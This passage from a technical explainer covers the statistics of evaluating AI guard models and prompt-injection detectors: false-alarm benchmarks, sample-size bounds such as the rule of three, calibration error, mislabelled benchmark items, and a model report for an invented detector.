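Developers also use tests that are deliberately unlike ordinary traffic, such as PHTest, which measures false alarms. WildGuard flagged 23% of PHTest's harmless prompts, compared with 20% for Qwen3Guard 8B, 12% for LLaDA-Guard and 5% for Llama Guard 3. The largest ShieldGemma model flagged only 2%, but its average F1 on the mixed sets was 0.36, so it probably avoids false alarms by flagging very little.

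NotInject is a similar test made of harmless prompts that contain words typical of prompt injections. Granite Guardian flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. LLaDA-Guard flagged none, but each group had only about 113 prompts, so its true false positive rate could still be around 2 or 3%.

As with Shire and Kim's security prompts, the false alarm rate in ordinary use depends on what share of real prompts resemble those in the test. If 1% of harmless prompts were like those in PHTest, WildGuard would flag 0.23% of all harmless prompts for that reason alone. Such false alarms matter most for the rarest harms. In WildChat, only 0.05% of queries concerned self-harm, so a self-harm filter with the same weakness would raise more than four false alarms of this kind for every real case, even if it made no other mistakes.

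Failure rates from tests made of difficult harmful requests also need to be adjusted for how often such requests occur in practice. GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate of 0.6% on copyright requests applies to requests already wrapped in a jailbreak, not to all conversations. Such tests are good for finding weaknesses and comparing models on the same prompts, but they don't measure how often a model fails in practice. Adding harder prompts can also raise the failure rate without the model getting any worse.

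Comparisons between old and new models can also mislead if developers choose prompts because the old model got them wrong. If two models each fail on 1% of harmful prompts, independently of each other, then on the prompts the first model failed, its failure rate is 100% and the second model's is 1%, although the two are equally safe. Running the old model again on those prompts wouldn't remove the bias unless its failures were mostly chance. A fair comparison needs hard prompts that developers chose without looking at either model's answers.

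## How many rare cases does a test need, and what should it report?

Suppose a detector catches all 30 attacks in a test. Its measured miss rate is 0%, but a detector that misses one attack in ten would also catch all 30 about 4% of the time. Adding 10,000 benign inputs to the test would not help distinguish the two detectors, because the miss rate depends only on attacks.

### The rule of three

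If a detector's true miss rate is *p* and the attacks in the test are independent of one another, the chance of no misses among *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call it the *rule of three*. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of AI models and gives the exact numbers. It takes 299 cases without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%, and 29,956 to show that it is below 0.01%. If 1 input in 1,000 is an attack, a tester must draw about 300,000 inputs at random to collect 300 attacks.

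Three hundred attacks are enough only if the detector misses none of them. If it misses some, the same reasoning gives the *Clopper–Pearson* bound, which is the miss rate at which so few misses would occur only 5% of the time. With one miss, the tester needs 473 attacks to show a rate below 1%, and with two misses, 628. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of passing the smallest test, which requires catching 299 attacks in a row. The test would need about 1,900 attacks to give that detector an 80% chance of showing a miss rate below 1%.

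Comparing two systems takes even more cases. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the rate of harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, the chance is 23%.

The bound also fails if the developer tried many detectors on the same attacks and reports only the best one, which may have done well by chance. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, address this problem for guard models made of a general language model and written instructions. They generate many versions of the instructions, use only the malicious cases to find those whose miss rate is provably low enough, and choose the one that lets the most benign cases through. They divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the versions to allow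 for the number of attempts. With 20 versions, each must pass at the 0.25% level, which raises the minimum from 299 attacks to about 600. In a second method, the developer keeps rewriting the instructions in response to the results, so the researchers also limit how much each result reveals about the test cases.

Finally, attacks in a test are rarely independent, because many are variants of the same template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of variants per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. If 300 attacks come from 12 templates and ρ is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 88 independent attacks. If the classifier misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is then roughly 3.4% instead of 1%.

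The unit of counting matters for the same reason. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a reference refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

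### False alarms need their own cases

The rule of three also applies to benign inputs. To show that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 benign inputs with no false alarms. Axelsson's requirement of less than 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000.

Small balanced test sets can't reliably show how precise a classifier will be when harmful items are rare. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a comparison of language models as content moderators, uses 198 to 200 items from each of seven benchmarks, about half of them benign. A model that raised no false alarms on 100 benign items could still have a false alarm rate of 3%. If only 1% of the items it screened were harmful, its precision could then be as low as 25%, even if it caught every harmful item.

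Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give formulas for the number of cases each measure needs. The standard error of a measured share *p* is about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* counts only the cases used to calculate the share, such as the flagged cases for precision. They suggest 95% intervals no more than 10 percentage points wide. Meeting that limit would take about 370 attacks for the invented detector's miss rate of 60% and about 380 alarms for its precision. The example has 100 attacks and 90 alarms.

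For the false alarm rate of 0.5%, the same formula gives a sample of only eight benign inputs. That is far too few, because an interval 10 points wide can't distinguish a rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, and that difference can determine whether the detector is usable. The tester should set a relative margin instead. Measuring the rate to within a fifth of its value takes about 96 false alarms, which means testing about 19,000 benign inputs.

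### Sampling the classes separately

To show a miss rate below 1% and a false alarm rate below 1 in 10,000, a tester can collect 300 attacks and 30,000 benign inputs separately. Finding 300 attacks by random sampling would take about 300,000 inputs, roughly ten times as many, when the base rate is 1 in 1,000.

The tester can then reweight the two classes, as described earlier, to forecast precision at any base rate. The uncertainty in this forecast depends mainly on how many attacks the detector caught and how many false alarms it raised. If *m* is the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the likelihood ratio of an alarm, (1 − *m*)/*f*, has an approximate 95% interval that runs from the estimate divided by *k* to the estimate multiplied by *k*, where

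$$k=\exp\!\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{m}{\text{hits}}+\frac{1-f}{\text{false alarms}}}\right)$$

With 40 hits and 50 false alarms, *k* is 1.44, so the invented detector's likelihood ratio is between 55 and 114.

An operator with unlabeled inputs can't sample by class, but can sample by score. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest has done this every day for over a year. The system picks each post with a probability proportional to its views times its risk score. A post that is ten times as likely to be picked counts a tenth as much in the estimate, so the emphasis on risky posts doesn't distort the result. A small constant added to every risk score ensures that low-scoring posts are sometimes picked too. Otherwise the sample would leave out the violations that the risk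 model misses.

Sampling by score can save many labels. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) describes a classifier for an uncommon topic in interview notes. In a simulation, drawing 60 paragraphs from each tenth of the score range reduced the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, divide the inputs into groups and favour likely errors within each group. With 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, their estimate of the error rate had about a ninth of the squared error of an estimate from a random sample. On a small breast cancer dataset, favouring likely errors without the groups did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combined method did better.

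The gain is smaller when the missed attacks get the same scores as benign inputs. Suppose an operator can label 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs in the example. A random sample contains about ten attacks, so the estimated miss rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. The operator could instead label all 90 alarms and 910 of the passed inputs, counting each of those 910 as 10.9 inputs. This reduces the standard error only to about 10 points, because the 910 inputs contain just five or six of the missed attacks. The operator can't use the scores to find more of them, because all the passed inputs have a score of 0.002.

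### Calibration error in small bins

ECE has a further problem in small samples: it is too high on average when the detector is well calibrated. Suppose a bin holds 20 inputs that each have a 50% chance of being an attack. The number of attacks will seldom be exactly ten, and ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error. In a calibrated detector with a true frequency of *p*ₖ in bin *k*, the average gap is

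$$\mathbb{E}\,|\,\bar s_k-\bar y_k\,|\approx0.8\sqrt{\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{n_k}}$$

With 200 inputs spread evenly over ten bins, this gives a perfectly calibrated detector an ECE of about 0.07, and with 20,000 inputs about 0.007. The recalibrated version of the invented detector has a true ECE of 0, but its measured ECE would be about 0.003 on a fresh sample of 1,000 inputs and about 0.001 on a fresh sample of 10,000.

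Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulating image classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models. In a separate simulation with evenly spread scores, reliably detecting a miscalibration of 2% took over 10,000 cases, and with fewer than 500 cases, only miscalibration above 10% could be reliably detected. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the bias of a binned estimate becomes negligible only when the number of bins is small compared with the number of cases. But wide bins can hide real errors, as the newsletter example showed. Lechuga López and colleagues found the same trade-off in their intensive-care data, where more bins revealed sharper calibration failures but made the estimates noisier, especially for uncommon conditions.

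Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased estimates of calibration error than bins of equal width. They also recommend two corrected estimators. One subtracts an estimate of the bias, and the other uses as many equal-count bins as possible while the observed frequency still rises from bin to bin. They chose a recalibration method for each of ten image models, and found the one with the lowest estimated true error for three models using ECE and for seven using the rising-bins estimator.

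However, equal-count bins are a poor choice for the invented detector. With ten bins of 1,000 inputs, the top bin contains all 90 alarms and 910 passed inputs. Its mean score is 8.7% and its observed frequency is about 4.6%, a gap of 4 percentage points, but the gap for the alarms alone is 51 points. When a class is rare, it is safer to put the bin boundaries at the thresholds operators use and to report the number of cases and an interval for each bin.

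Medical statisticians have long used rules of thumb for the size of such tests. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, cite a minimum of 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. They recommend calculating the size needed for each model instead. To show why, they tested a well-calibrated model of deterioration in covid-19 on 100 random samples of 100 patients each. Among patients with a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk ranged from about 60% to 100% across the samples. Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021), in *External validation of clinical prediction models*, found in simulations that even 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without were often too few to estimate calibration precisely.

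### Wrong labels

A few wrong labels can distort a test's results more than a small sample does. Suppose 0.5% of the labels in each class of the 10,000-input example are wrong. About 50 benign inputs are then labelled "attack", alongside 99 or 100 real attacks, so a third of the inputs labelled as attacks are benign. A perfect detector would seem to miss 33% of attacks, and the invented detector's miss rate would appear to be 73% instead of 60%. The false alarm rate would hardly change, because at most one attack is likely to be mixed in with the 9,900 benign inputs.

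The same arithmetic applies at Pinterest, where Dobi and colleagues use a language model to label sampled posts. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are wrong. When the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, they correct the prevalence estimate using the labeller's error rates and the formula given earlier for the share of flagged inputs.

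Published benchmarks for guard models contain many disputed labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a guard model from Astroware AI, describes an audit of 1,420 cases in which the model's verdict differed from the benchmark's label. The auditors judged the label wrong in 731 cases (51.5%) and the model wrong in 648, and left 41 undecided. Wrong labels accounted for 77% of the apparent misses but only 3% of the apparent false alarms. One of the apparent misses was a request for a joke about men, which the benchmark had labelled harmful. Correcting the labels reduced the smaller model's miss rate from 9.5% to 3.1% and its false alarm rate from 4.3% to 3.2%.

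These corrected rates probably make the model look better than it is. Astroware judged the labels by its own written policy, which it had also used to generate the training data, so some labels it judged wrong may reflect a stricter policy. The audit also covered only cases where the model and the benchmark disagreed. If the benchmark labels a harmful prompt safe and the model passes it, that counts as a success, and nobody reviewed such cases. The paper calls its correction conservative because the auditors didn't review every failure, but reviewing more failures would not find these misses.

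Another audit found errors in the opposite direction. *CourtGuard* (2026) reviewed content that its own system flagged but the benchmark did not, and changed a label only if all three human auditors agreed with the system's reasoning. It reports changing 14.67% of labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% in ToxicChat, one of the benchmarks on which Astroware tested HaloGuard. The two audits used different policies, and each started from cases where its own system disagreed with the benchmark's labels, so it isn't surprising that each favoured its own system.

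The 51.5% in the HaloGuard audit is also not the share of wrong labels in the benchmarks as a whole. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) explains that test sets built from a model's failures contain an unusually high share of label errors, because a correct verdict on a mislabelled case looks like a failure. In one such set of photographs, an estimated 14.7% of the labels were still wrong after its creators removed 2,280 images with debatable labels.

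A fairer audit would also include a random sample of the cases where the label and the verdict agree, and reviewers would not see the verdict. When the rare class is small, testers can recheck every case labelled rare. In the example, rechecking about 150 labels would find nearly all the errors that distort the miss rate.

### A model report

Few published results contain enough information to calculate these intervals. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Kaur's reporting template includes both numbers, the unit of counting, the degree of clustering and an exact upper bound. People testing a detector should also report where the cases in each class came from, how they sampled and checked them, and whether anyone chose the threshold on the same data.

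Here is a report for the invented detector at a threshold of 0.5, assuming independent cases and correct labels. The intervals for precision treat the base rate as known:

| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 100 attacks, 9,900 benign | |
| Miss rate | 60 of 100 (60%) | 50% to 70% |
| False alarm rate | 50 of 9,900 (0.51%) | 0.38% to 0.67% |
| Precision if 10% of inputs are attacks | 90% | 86% to 93% |
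| Precision if 1% are attacks | 44% | 36% to 54% |
| Precision if 0.1% are attacks | 7.3% | 5.2% to 10% |
| Attacks among flagged inputs (mean score 95%) | 40 of 90 (44%) | 34% to 55% |
| Attacks among passed inputs (mean score 0.2%) | 60 of 9,910 (0.61%) | 0.46% to 0.78% |
| Brier score, detector / constant 0.01 | 0.0105 / 0.0099 | |
| Log loss, detector / constant 0.01 | 0.0544 / 0.0560 | |

Both mean scores lie far outside the intervals for the observed frequencies, so chance can't explain the miscalibration. The table leaves out ECE because the constant answer would get a perfect score on it. A security team that expects 1 attack in 1,000 inputs can see that between 90% and 95% of its alarms would be false, and that the detector would still miss at least half of the attacks.
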